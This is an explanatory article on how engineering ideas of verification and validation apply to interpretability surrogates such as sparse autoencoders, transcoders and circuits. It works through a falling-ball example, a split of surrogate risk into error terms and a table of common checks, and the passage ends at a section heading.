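# Verification and validation of interpretability surrogates for neural networks

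## What are verification, validation and an interpretability surrogate?

An interpretability surrogate is a simpler model that researchers study in place of a neural network. A large network computes its answers with billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell what it is doing by looking at those numbers. The surrogate imitates some part of the network in a form researchers can read, and they apply what they learn from it to the original. The main kinds are sparse autoencoders, transcoders and circuits.

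Engineers have used similar stand-ins, computer simulations of physical systems, for decades. Before trusting a simulation, they check whether they built and computed it correctly, which is called verification, and whether it represents the real system well enough for their purpose, which is called validation. Both checks apply to surrogates, because a correctly computed surrogate can still misdescribe the network, and a mistake may make a surrogate appear to match the network.

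### Two questions about a simulation

Engineers use "verify" and "validate" as technical terms with different meanings, although a thesaurus lists them as synonyms. *Verification of Codes and Calculations* (Roache, 1998), a paper on fluid-flow simulation, summarizes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations", which Roache takes from Boehm and Blottner. Barry Boehm was writing about software products. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes his 1984 wording, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

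The formal definitions took longer to settle. Oberkampf and Trucano (2007) recount in *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published a set in 1984. People who simulate physical systems came to find these definitions confusing, partly because they did not directly address comparing results with the real world. The US Department of Defense wrote its own, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) then adopted very similar ones. In the AIAA/ASME wording, verification means determining that an implementation accurately represents both "the developer's conceptual description of the model" and the solution to that model. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model".

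Validation depends on the model's intended use. According to the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a validation assessment is well defined only once someone has specified the quantities of interest and the accuracy that the use requires. The same simulation may estimate the average stress in a component well and the maximum stress poorly. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides, gives the example of a city traffic model, which planners who care about rush hour should test on rush-hour data and not on data from a quiet Sunday morning. The claim "this model is validated" is therefore incomplete unless it names a use. Roache goes further and holds that nobody can validate a code, only a calculation or a range of calculations made with it. Verification and validation both measure differences, and someone then has to judge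 whether those differences are small enough.

Other fields use these terms differently. Systems engineers have their own definitions of verification and validation, and computer scientists use "formal verification" to mean mathematical proof that a program has a stated property.

### A falling ball, with and without air

Suppose a light ball, roughly a basketball, is dropped from 20 metres, and air resistance makes its speed level off at 20 metres per second. The acceleration of gravity, $g$, is rounded to 10 metres per second squared. A model with air resistance, $dv/dt = g(1 - v^2/20^2)$, where $v$ is the speed, gives a fall time of 2.17 seconds. Suppose a stopwatch measures the same time. An engineer has written a simpler model that leaves out air resistance. In that model, a fall from height $h$ takes exactly $\sqrt{2h/g}$ seconds, or 2.00 seconds from 20 metres.

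The engineer's program calculates the fall in short time steps instead of using the formula. At each step it adds the current speed times the step length to the distance fallen, then increases the speed by $g$ times the step length. When the ball passes ground level, the program draws a straight line between the last two positions to find the landing time.

Code verification means checking that the software carries out the intended algorithm correctly, usually by running it on a problem with a known answer. Here the formula gives the answer, so the results should approach 2.00 seconds as the steps get shorter. With steps of a third, a sixth and a twelfth of a second, the program gives 2.17, 2.08 and 2.04 seconds. The error halves each time the step halves, as theory predicts for this method. If the engineer had typed 9 where the model has 10, the results would have approached 2.11 instead.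 Roy, in the encyclopedia entry *Verification*, calls this comparison of actual and theoretical convergence the most rigorous test of a code.

Most serious models have no such formula. Engineers then often choose a solution first and add a term to the equations so that the solution satisfies them exactly. This is the method of manufactured solutions. The altered equations usually describe nothing physical, but Oberkampf and Trucano point out that this does not matter, because verification concerns only the algorithm and the coding.

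Solution verification means estimating how far one computed result lies from the exact solution of the stated problem. It is separate from checking the program for bugs, because even a bug-free program, run with steps of a third of a second, gets the landing time wrong by 0.17 seconds. Engineers usually don't know the exact solution, so they estimate the error from how much the result changes when they refine the calculation. Going from steps of a third to steps of a sixth changes the landing time by about 0.08 seconds. If the method's error halves when the step halves, about 0.08 seconds of error remains, which puts the exact answer near 2.00 seconds. Even a good code needs this check on each new problem, because its record on earlier problems gives no estimate of its error on the new one. Roache complains that buyers of commercial software expect a "really good code" to spare them this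 work.

Unlike verification, validation requires measurements of a real ball. Oberkampf and Trucano divide it into three parts. The engineer compares the model's results with measurements, extends the model from the measured conditions to those of the intended use, and decides whether the expected accuracy there is adequate. In the example, the airless model's landing time from 20 metres is 0.17 seconds too short. That is accurate enough for someone who only drops balls from 20 metres and can tolerate an error of a quarter of a second, but not for someone who wants the landing time from 80 metres, where no one has taken a measurement. The model gives 4.00 seconds for that fall and the ball takes 5.38, because air resistance grows with speed and the ball has time to build up more speed in a longer fall.

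The engineering societies disagree about what validation covers. The AIAA guide uses the term only for comparison with measurements, and treats extrapolation and the decision on adequacy as separate activities. The ASME guide includes all three in validation. A reader who sees the word "validated" therefore has to find out which definition was meant.

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until it agrees with data from its target. If our engineer lowered $g$ from 10 to about 8.5, the airless model would give 2.17 seconds from 20 metres, matching the stopwatch. From 80 metres it would give 4.34 seconds, still a second short, because the fit relies on a false value for gravity and the model still leaves out the air. Oberkampf and Trucano accept calibration as a practical step when the predictions stay very close to the data, but not as a substitute for validation. A real test uses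 measurements that played no part in the fitting. They warn that "knowing the 'correct answer' beforehand is extremely seductive, even to a saint", so preferably the analyst has not seen the measurements either.

There is also a less honest-looking way to reach 2.17 seconds, and the engineer has already stumbled on it.

| | Fall from 20 m | Fall from 80 m |
|---|---|---|
| Real ball, and model with air | 2.17 s | 5.38 s |
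| Model without air, exact solution | 2.00 s | 4.00 s |
| Model without air, steps of a third of a second | 2.17 s | 4.17 s |
| Model without air, $g$ calibrated to 8.5 | 2.17 s | 4.34 s |

The first run, which used the coarsest steps, matched the measured time because two errors cancelled. Leaving out air resistance made the ball arrive 0.17 seconds early, and the coarse steps made it arrive 0.17 seconds late. Anyone who compared only that run with the stopwatch would have concluded that air resistance does not matter. Refining the steps improves the computation but moves its result away from the measured time, so an engineer who went by agreement alone would go back to the coarse steps. At 80 metres the errors no longer cancel, because the error from the missing air is eight times as large while the error from the steps is unchanged.

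The main reason for doing verification before validation is that programming errors and numerical inaccuracies can cancel one another and, as Oberkampf and Trucano warn, give "the illusion of an accurate representation" of the measurements. They add that an analyst who already knows whether the match is good will find it hard to assess the numerical accuracy without bias. Roache wants verification complete before any comparison with experiment. The National Research Council describes the aim as getting the "right answer for the right reason", and a match on its own cannot establish the reason.

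### Why networks need surrogates

The target of an interpretability surrogate is another program, the original network, rather than a physical object such as a ball, so separating verification from validation takes some care.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Its internal state at any point is a list of numbers called the activation vector. In the simplest case, each number is the output of one unit, or neuron. Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, which makes the network harder to read than if each neuron stood for one concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. This is called superposition.

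A small example shows how superposition could work. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its activation vector is a point in a plane. The layer represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart, one of them along the first neuron's axis. Each feature on its own makes the first neuron nonzero, so that neuron's value alone does not always reveal which feature is present. The two neurons together identify the feature as long as only one is active at a time. If all three are active with equal strength, their directions add up to zero, and the vector does not show that any of them is active. Superposition works only when few features are active at once.

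Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the general hypothesis as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation vector of $n$ numbers, each $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction of one feature, and $a_j$, which is never negative and usually zero, is the strength of that feature on the current input. The number of features, $m$, is much larger than $n$. Researchers can record $\mathbf{x}$ but do not know the $\mathbf{f}_j$ or the $a_j$, and the equation itself is a hypothesis about the network.

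### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover such a decomposition. It has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} .$$

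The list $\mathbf{z}$ has $m$ entries, one for each latent (a unit that the SAE has learned). $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights with a row for each latent, and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}$ holds a learned offset for each. The function $f$ keeps most latents at zero; a common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the decoder, column $j$ of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ that latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction when it is active, $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed offset, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt vector. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Dictionaries are large. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model with activation vectors of 2,304 numbers, Korznikov and colleagues train SAEs with 73,728 latents, 32 for every number in the vector.

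Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathbf{x}} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} |z_j| \right).$$

The outer sum, divided by $N$, averages the loss over $N$ recorded activation vectors. The first term inside the brackets is the squared error, often written $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$, which adds up the squared differences between the $n$ numbers of the original vector and those of the rebuilt one. The second term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the absolute values of the $m$ latents, so every active latent adds to the loss. The researcher picks $\lambda$ to set how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Some versions drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly.

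Engineers would call this training calibration, because it adjusts parameters until the surrogate agrees with data from the network. The true feature directions $\mathbf{f}_j$ do not appear in the loss. The method assumes that a dictionary with low error and few active latents will have $\mathbf{d}_j$ that line up with the $\mathbf{f}_j$, which Korznikov and colleagues call a "fundamental premise". This assumption is easy to overlook because many papers call the latents "features" too. Latents belong to the surrogate, and whether a given latent matches any feature of the original network has to be tested.

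### Transcoders, replacement models and circuits

An SAE describes a network's state at one point but not how the network gets from one state to the next. In a language model, much of that computation happens in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process the vector for each token, or piece of text, separately, while attention layers move information between tokens. A transcoder is a surrogate for an MLP. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give it the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but train it to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. They keep the sparsity penalty, and the squared error becomes $\|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2$, where $\text{TC}(\mathbf{x})$ is the transcoder's output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) defines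 transcoders as "sparse, learned approximations of MLP layers".

Researchers can then replace the network's MLPs with the transcoders. The result is a replacement model, which Ameisen and colleagues study "as a proxy for the original model". They use cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Because errors build up from layer to layer, they also make a local replacement model for each prompt. This model adds back the transcoders' exact errors on that prompt and holds the attention patterns at their values in the original network. Its output on that prompt equals the original's by construction, but the researchers caution that this does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

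A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that accounts for most of the network's behaviour on some task. The components may be neurons, attention heads or latents. Dunefsky and colleagues use transcoders to calculate how much an earlier latent contributes directly to a later one at the same token. They multiply the earlier latent's activation by the dot product of its decoder direction and the later latent's encoder weights. The activation changes with the input, but the dot product is fixed after training. Starting from a latent of interest, they keep the largest contributions, repeat the calculation for each latent they have kept, and join the resulting paths into a circuit. Errors in the transcoders carry over to the circuit. If the transcoders misrepresent the MLPs, the circuit may correctly describe the replacement model but not the original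 network.

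## Which comparisons count as verification when the thing modelled is itself a program?

Comparing a surrogate with the problem its designers set the computer counts as verification, and comparing it with the original network counts as validation. An engineering rule of thumb separates the two by subject matter instead. Pronskikh, in *Computer modeling and simulation*, quotes a practitioner as saying that verification "deals with mathematics" and validation "deals with physics". That rule doesn't help here because a neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so any comparison with it is mathematics too.

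### From hypothesis to trained surrogate

Engineers start from a physical system, form an idea of how it works, write that idea as equations, and have a computer solve the equations approximately. An interpretability surrogate is built in similar steps. The table compares a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the falling ball.

| Link in the chain | Falling ball | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The ball | The original network |
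| Hypothesis | Gravity matters and air does not | Activations are sparse sums of features |
| Stated problem | The equation without air, and the height of the drop | The training objective, the architecture and the training data |
| Computed result | The landing time the program gives | The weights at which training stopped |

Verification compares the last row with the row above it, while validation compares it with the first row. For the SAE, the exact solution of the stated problem is the set of weights that minimizes the loss.

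The two columns differ in what it takes to state the problem. An engineer can write down the equation for a falling ball without dropping one, but the stated problem for an SAE includes many activation vectors copied from the network. The two kinds of comparison are easy to confuse because the network is both part of the problem and the thing to be explained. A low training loss, for example, shows that the surrogate agrees well with recorded activations, but not whether training found the exact solution, because that depends on how low the loss could have gone.

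The stated problem is also less closely tied to the hypothesis for an SAE than for the ball. The ball's equation is the hypothesis in mathematical form, whereas the SAE's loss does not include the network's features. Even if activations are sparse sums of features, a dictionary of other directions may therefore have the lowest loss.

A neural network is much easier to study than a physical object such as a ball. Researchers can read every number inside the network, repeat a run and get the same result apart from rounding, and overwrite any value to see what changes.

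### How engineers classify simplified models

Engineers also build simplified models of programs, replacing a detailed simulation that takes too long to run with a faster stand-in. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) defines a surrogate as a data-driven emulator of a simulation's input-output mapping and distinguishes it from the "simplified interpretable proxy" of explainable machine learning. The two have nearly opposite purposes. An emulator saves computing time but, as the survey notes, obscures how the inputs drive the result. Engineers also use emulators when they can no longer run the simulation, and the chapter *Historical Perspective* mentions expired licences and overloaded supercomputers. Researchers who train an SAE can still run the network, but they want something they can read, so getting the outputs right is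 not enough.

The National Research Council calls the comparison between an emulator and its simulation neither verification nor validation. It covers such models in a separate chapter and treats substituting one model for another as a source of uncertainty. The chapter distinguishes emulators, which engineers fit to a limited number of runs while treating the simulation as a black box, from reduced-order models, which they derive by projecting the simulation's equations onto a few dimensions that account for most of its behaviour. SAEs and transcoders resemble emulators because they are fitted to recorded data, while a circuit cut from the network's own components is closer to a reduced-order model.

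Usage is also unsettled for similar cases. When two different programs solve the same equations, some communities call the comparison between them verification. The National Research Council does not, and warns that the reference program may also be impossible to verify. Jebeile and Ardourel, in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, count comparison with an already validated program as validation, useful when measurements are scarce. The Council does, however, accept comparison with a run of the same program at much finer resolution as solution verification. By analogy, one could treat the original network as the fine calculation, the surrogate as the coarse one, and the difference between them as numerical error.

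The analogy fails because refining a surrogate's computation does not make it converge to the network. Shorter time steps bring the ball program closer to the exact solution of its equation, but longer training brings an SAE closer to its lowest loss, and the SAE with the lowest loss may still misdescribe the network. From here on, therefore, verification means comparison with the stated problem, and validation means comparison with the original network for an intended use. A mathematical proof that a surrogate stays close to the network is evidence for validation under this usage, although computer scientists would call it formal verification.

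Validation does not require a physical target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) reports Giuseppe Primiero's argument that for some agent-based simulations, the standard of comparison is an intended system rather than an existing one. But the target must be something an explanation can fit or fail to fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks qualify because they contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

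### Why agreement on similar data is weak evidence

Training an SAE is calibration, so researchers need to test the result on activations they kept out of training, to guard against a surrogate that has merely memorised its data. But if the held-out texts come from the same collection as the training texts, and the score is the same squared error that training reduced, a good score mostly confirms that the fitting worked. This is a real test only if the SAE will be used to reconstruct more activations of the same kind.

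*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) criticises a similar practice in hydrology. Modellers split their measurements in two, tune the model on the first part, and call the comparison with the second part "verification". The comparison typically goes badly, so they adjust the parameters again, and the second part becomes more calibration data. The paper calls the outcome "forced empirical adequacy". It also cites a review of five studies that compared models' forecasts with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, and in several cases the modellers had calibrated on records too short to cover the range of natural conditions. An SAE researcher who chooses the sparsity setting $\lambda$ by looking at held-out scores has likewise turned the held-out data into calibration data.

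### A general measure of fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides a single formula for how well a surrogate does, which helps in comparing tests as different as reconstruction error and circuit experiments. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper argues that interpretability has similar artefacts, such as plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate model used to answer questions about the network.

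A researcher first chooses three things. The query distribution $\mu$ determines which questions the surrogate has to answer and how often each comes up. A query can be any well-defined question, such as what the network would output if a certain activation had the value 3. The set $\mathcal{E}$ contains the admissible explanations, for instance all circuits, or all SAEs with a given number of latents. The discrepancy $D$ measures how wrong an answer is. The risk of an explanation $e$ is then its average discrepancy:

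$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big].$$

Here $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the input distribution under study, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to query $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the surrogate's answer, and $\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}$ is the average over queries drawn from $\mu$. A risk of zero means the surrogate gets essentially every query right.

Several existing scores are special cases. Interchange-intervention accuracy is how often the surrogate predicts the output correctly after researchers replace an internal value with the one it takes on another input. It equals $1 - L_\mu$ if the queries are those replacements and $D$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. An SAE's reconstruction error equals $L_\mu$ if each query is a request for the activation vector on some input and $D$ is the squared error.

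The choice of $\mu$ and $D$ reflects the intended use, which also sets how low the risk has to be. Researchers using the framework can still choose queries that favour a preferred explanation, but they have to declare that choice.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four ways an interpretability result can go wrong. Estimation error covers variation between random seeds, datasets and settings, and statistical errors such as running many tests without correcting for their number. Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation fits the network poorly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim, for example when they show that a concept can be decoded from the activations and conclude that the network computes it.

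The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems because better estimates of uncertainty do not remove it. Its example is a tiny network that copies a yes-or-no input to two internal units and outputs yes if either unit is on. If the only query is for the output on ordinary inputs, a circuit with just the first unit, one with just the second and one with both all have zero risk. Preferring the smallest circuit does not single one out, since the two one-unit circuits are the same size.

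We can add two queries, one that forces the first unit on and one that forces the second on. If all three queries are equally likely and the input is yes half the time, each one-unit circuit now has a risk of 1/6, because it gives the wrong answer half the time when the experimenter forces on the unit it leaves out. Only the two-unit circuit still has zero risk. The paper mainly recommends richer queries when the ambiguity comes from redundant pathways inside the network. For SAEs, where the ambiguity comes mainly from too many dictionaries fitting the data, it recommends narrowing the set of admissible explanations.

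### Splitting the risk of a trained surrogate

The risk formula does not say whether a poor surrogate needs more training, a different objective or a different design. To find out, compare three surrogates from the same admissible set. Let $\hat{e}$ be the one that training produced, $e_J$ the one that exactly minimises the training objective $J$, and $e^*$ the one with the lowest risk. Then

$$L(\hat{e}) = \underbrace{L(\hat{e}) - L(e_J)}_{\text{computing error}} + \underbrace{L(e_J) - L(e^*)}_{\text{objective error}} + \underbrace{L(e^*)}_{\text{class error}} .$$

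Computing error comes from coding mistakes and from training that stopped short of the optimum. Objective error arises when the objective rewards something other than what the use requires, or when the training data differ from the inputs that matter. Class error is the risk that remains even with the best surrogate of the chosen kind, so neither longer training nor a better objective can reduce it. Verification covers only computing error. Validation covers the other two, which can both be large even when the surrogate is computed perfectly.

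For example, suppose the network's activation vector on some input is $(1, 0.3)$. The surrogate has a single latent, whose direction is the unit vector along the first axis, so training only sets the latent's value $z$. Let the risk be the squared error, $(1-z)^2 + 0.09$. The 0.09 is class error, because this surrogate cannot represent the second coordinate. The risk is lowest at $z = 1$, but the training objective adds a sparsity penalty of $0.4z$, so its exact minimum is at $z = 0.8$.

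| Where training stops | Training objective | Computing error | Objective error | Class error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 0.6$ (too early, coming from below) | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| $z = 0.9$ (too early, coming from above) | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| $z = 0.8$ (exact optimum) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

In the middle row the computing error is negative because training stopped too early, which improved the surrogate by offsetting part of the damage done by the penalty. Coarse time steps made up for the missing air resistance in the same way. A researcher who looked only at the risk would prefer the unfinished run and might conclude that the objective is better than it is. The training objective does not have this problem, since no surrogate in the set can score below the exact optimum. Solution verification should therefore measure both how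 far the objective is from its minimum and how much the remaining gap matters for the quantity of interest.

For a real SAE, nobody knows $e_J$. The loss has many local minima, and several dictionaries might tie for the lowest value, in which case the first two terms depend on which one we pick. Researchers can estimate parts of the split but usually cannot report exact values for all three terms.

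The split covers two of the four failure modes, misspecification and estimation error. Misspecification is class error. For estimation error, variation between random seeds falls mostly under computing error and variation between training samples under objective error. The split misses non-identifiability, because incompatible surrogates can have exactly the same risk. It also misses a mismatch between measurement and claim, because then $L$ itself measures the wrong thing. A conclusion drawn from the surrogate could therefore be false even if all three terms were zero.

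### What common tests answer

The table below sorts common practices by what each one compares.

| Practice | What it compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Test the encoder, decoder and loss on inputs with hand-calculated answers | Software and intended algorithm | Code verification |
| Check the computed gradients against the effect of tiny changes to the weights | Software and intended algorithm | Code verification |
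| Train longer, or from several random starts, and compare the final losses | Trained result and best known solution | Solution verification |
| Train on artificial data with planted features | Learned dictionary and known features | Code verification if the planted dictionary is the known optimum; otherwise a test of the whole method |
| Report the loss on the training data | Surrogate and the activations it was fitted to | Calibration |
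| Measure reconstruction error on held-out text of the same kind | Surrogate and similar activations | Validation for a narrow use, close to calibration |
| Measure reconstruction error on a different kind of text | Surrogate and unfamiliar activations | Validation for reconstruction on that text |
| Put the reconstruction back into the network and measure the change in output | Altered and original outputs | Validation for preserving outputs |
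| Compare dictionaries from different seeds | One surrogate and another | Neither alone; disagreement may come from computing error or non-identifiability |
| Have people or language models label the latents | Latents and human concepts | Neither alone; it describes the surrogate |
| Repeat the analysis on random weights (a null control) | Scores on the trained and random networks | Whether the score can support a claim about learning |
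| Carry out interchange interventions | Predicted and actual effects of a change | Validation of causal claims, including mechanistic faithfulness |
| Prove a bound on the difference between surrogate and network | Surrogate and network on all inputs in a range | Validation by means of formal verification |
| Use the surrogate for a practical task and compare with simpler methods | Performance and the requirements of the task | Validation for that task |

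Planted-feature tests are the hardest to classify as verification or validation. If the method misses the planted features, the fault may lie in the code, the training run or the objective. If it finds them, the result supports the software and the method, but the test does not involve the original network.

### Can anyone keep the two questions apart?

Some philosophers doubt that verification and validation can be separated in practice. They start from the Duhem problem, which is that an experiment always tests a bundle of hypotheses together. When a simulation disagrees with measurements, either the model of the world or the approximations that made it computable may be at fault. When it agrees, errors in the two may have cancelled.

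Jebeile and Ardourel set out Eric Winsberg's argument that verification seldom succeeds, because mathematicians can rarely show that the computed results of a complex, non-linear model are close to the exact solution of the original equations. Modellers therefore rely on known solutions, other simulations, physical intuition and real data together, and in Winsberg's words "simulation results are sanctioned all at once". Johannes Lenhard adds that a simulation has no definite behaviour until modellers set its parameters. They choose those values partly to fit data, so some validation comes before verification.

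Margaret Morrison replies that Winsberg overstates the entanglement. She argues that errors in past calculations do not make numerical methods unsound in general, and that engineers follow a structured sequence of checks, including manufactured solutions and error estimates, each with its own justification. She concedes that the error from replacing continuous equations with discrete steps is particularly hard to estimate. In reply to Lenhard, Jebeile and Ardourel argue that modellers may go back and forth between verification and validation while tuning, but can still do each separately once they have fixed the parameters.

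Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that the answer depends on the field. They accept Winsberg's argument for climate science, but point out that engineers in safety-critical fields use formal verification. One tool proved that the Airbus A340's 132,000 lines of flight-control software contain no run-time errors. Another checked the triangular mesh of an ocean model that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study hurricane storm surges. In a survey of 283 people who work with simulations, 21 percent said they verified models with formal methods, and 36 percent with systematic trial and error. These cases show that engineers can check a good deal without measuring the world, but they don't fully answer Winsberg's argument. A program without run-time errors on a well-formed mesh can still give a result far from the exact solution, and Winsberg doubted that anyone could establish how far.

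Pronskikh instead divides the work between the parts of a model and the whole. A model of a particle accelerator contains elementary parts, such as the equations for the magnetic field of a single magnet, which modellers can check against exact solutions. The model of the whole accelerator has no exact solution, so its users have to compare it with measurements. The two checks stay separate as long as nobody alters the verified parts to make the whole model fit the measurements better. Pronskikh accepts that keeping them separate is not always feasible.

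SAEs and transcoders fall between these positions. Their software consists of a few short operations that researchers can test separately, as Pronskikh recommends, and artificial data can provide known answers. Winsberg's doubt applies to the training run, because no one can generally prove that training came close to the lowest possible loss. Verification and validation still remain distinct, because a researcher with only a rough estimate of the computing error can keep it apart from the other errors, provided they did not use the validation score to decide when to stop training. In the small example above, a researcher who stopped at $z = 0.9$ because the risk was lowest there would have mixed the two in the way Winsberg describes. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the code, the objective and the stopping rule before looking at the validation results.

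### Groundwater and fixed programs

Oreskes and colleagues make a more radical objection. They take "verify" to mean "establish as true", which they argue is possible only in a closed system, one whose components are all independently established and known to be correct. Models of nature are always open. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water passes through rock at every point, but geologists have measurements from only a few places, and on a smaller scale than the model uses. Those measurements also rest on assumptions about instruments and chemistry. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, and that observations can only partially confirm one.

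Oreskes and colleagues suspected that the same was true of many artificial intelligence models, but they had in mind programs that model something else. Here the program is itself the thing being modelled, so much of the argument about openness does not apply. Researchers know every weight of the network exactly and don't have to estimate missing values, as geologists do between boreholes. Oreskes and colleagues write that people build models because they lack full access to the phenomena, but interpretability researchers build them because they can't understand a network to which they have full access.

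The argument from non-uniqueness still applies when the thing modelled is a program. More than one model can produce the same output, so a match does not show that a particular model is right. Inferring that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it must be raining because someone who planned to stay at home on a rainy day is at home. The two-unit network had this problem even though every detail of it was known. Full access does make it easier to get more evidence. A hydrologist may have no further data to decide between two models, while an interpretability researcher can usually run another intervention. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Errors that cancel out also remain possible, but researchers can look for them by examining the surrogate one part at a time.

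In practice, no one can test a surrogate on more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{4699}$ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Groundwater models failed when conditions moved outside the calibration records, and a surrogate can fail in the same way when users write prompts unlike the texts it was trained on. The network does not change on its own as a river basin does, but its developers may train it further, and the existing evidence then applies to an earlier program.

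Defining validation relative to an intended use answers part of the objection, because the model then has to be accurate enough for that use rather than true. Oreskes and colleagues considered this approach in the case of nuclear waste, where some modellers asked only that a model be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. They replied that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. Similarly, comparing a surrogate with the network cannot show how much error a safety decision should tolerate.

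## How can one check that a surrogate was coded and trained correctly?

Researchers can check a surrogate's code by running it on cases with known answers. Checking the training run is harder, because they have to estimate how far the result is from an unknown optimum.

### Tests with exact answers

To put a surrogate inside a network, software reads the activation vector at some point, passes it to the surrogate and writes the result back. The simplest test of this software replaces the surrogate with an identity map, which returns its input unchanged, so the network's output must stay the same. If the output changes, the software may be writing to a different place from the one it reads, or altering the vector on the way. A transcoder stands in for an MLP, so the equivalent test uses an exact copy of the MLP instead of an identity map.

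An identity map leaves the output unchanged at any layer, so this test can't detect whether the software is using the wrong layer. To check that, researchers can compare the vector the software reads with one they have calculated separately by running the network only up to the intended layer. They should also replace the vector with zeros once. If the output still doesn't change, the software is probably not writing anything back to the network.

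A second test adds the surrogate's stored error to its output. Since $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) = \mathbf{x}$, the sum must restore the original activation and therefore the network's original output. The local replacement models of Ameisen and colleagues rely on this. The test catches an error vector stored for the wrong token or prompt, but even a surrogate with random weights passes, so passing is no evidence of quality. The test also needs some tolerance for rounding, because many networks run in bfloat16, a number format in which the next number after 256 is 258. Repeating the test in a more precise format helps separate rounding from mistakes.

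Training relies on gradients, the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight $\theta$. Researchers can check them by moving one weight a small distance $h$ in each direction:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} \approx \frac{J(\theta + h) - J(\theta - h)}{2h}.$$

The surrogate with a single latent from the previous section has the training objective $J(z) = (1-z)^2 + 0.09 + 0.4z$, whose slope at $z = 0.6$ is −0.4. A finite difference with $h = 0.01$ confirms this, since the objective is 0.4861 at $z = 0.61$ and 0.4941 at $z = 0.59$, and $(0.4861 - 0.4941)/0.02 = -0.4$. Code that left the sparsity penalty out of the gradient would return −0.8. The same example tests the training loop, which should settle at $z = 0.8$ from any starting point.

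Correct code sometimes fails a finite-difference check. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes SAEs that use JumpReLU, a function that sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. A tiny change in the threshold usually leaves the latent's value unchanged, so the true slope is zero, and training with it could never adjust the threshold. The designers therefore substitute an invented slope for inputs near the threshold. With their settings, an input of 1.5 and a threshold of 1.1 give a slope of about −0.55, while the finite difference is 0. A tester has to compare the code's slope with the designers' formula instead.

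Another test is to make a change that should not affect the surrogate's predictions and check that they stay the same. For example, after training, Anthropic rescales each latent so that its decoder direction has length 1, and multiplies the encoder weights and offset by the old length to compensate. The rescaled SAE should make the same predictions as before. Checking this would expose a gap in the published recipe, which gives new weights and offsets but no new JumpReLU threshold. If the old length is 2, the threshold is 1.1 and the encoder computes 0.8, the latent is off. After rescaling, the encoder computes 1.6, so the latent turns on unless the threshold also doubles. Anthropic's code may well handle this, but someone who followed the published recipe literally would alter the surrogate.

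### Matching the conditions of training

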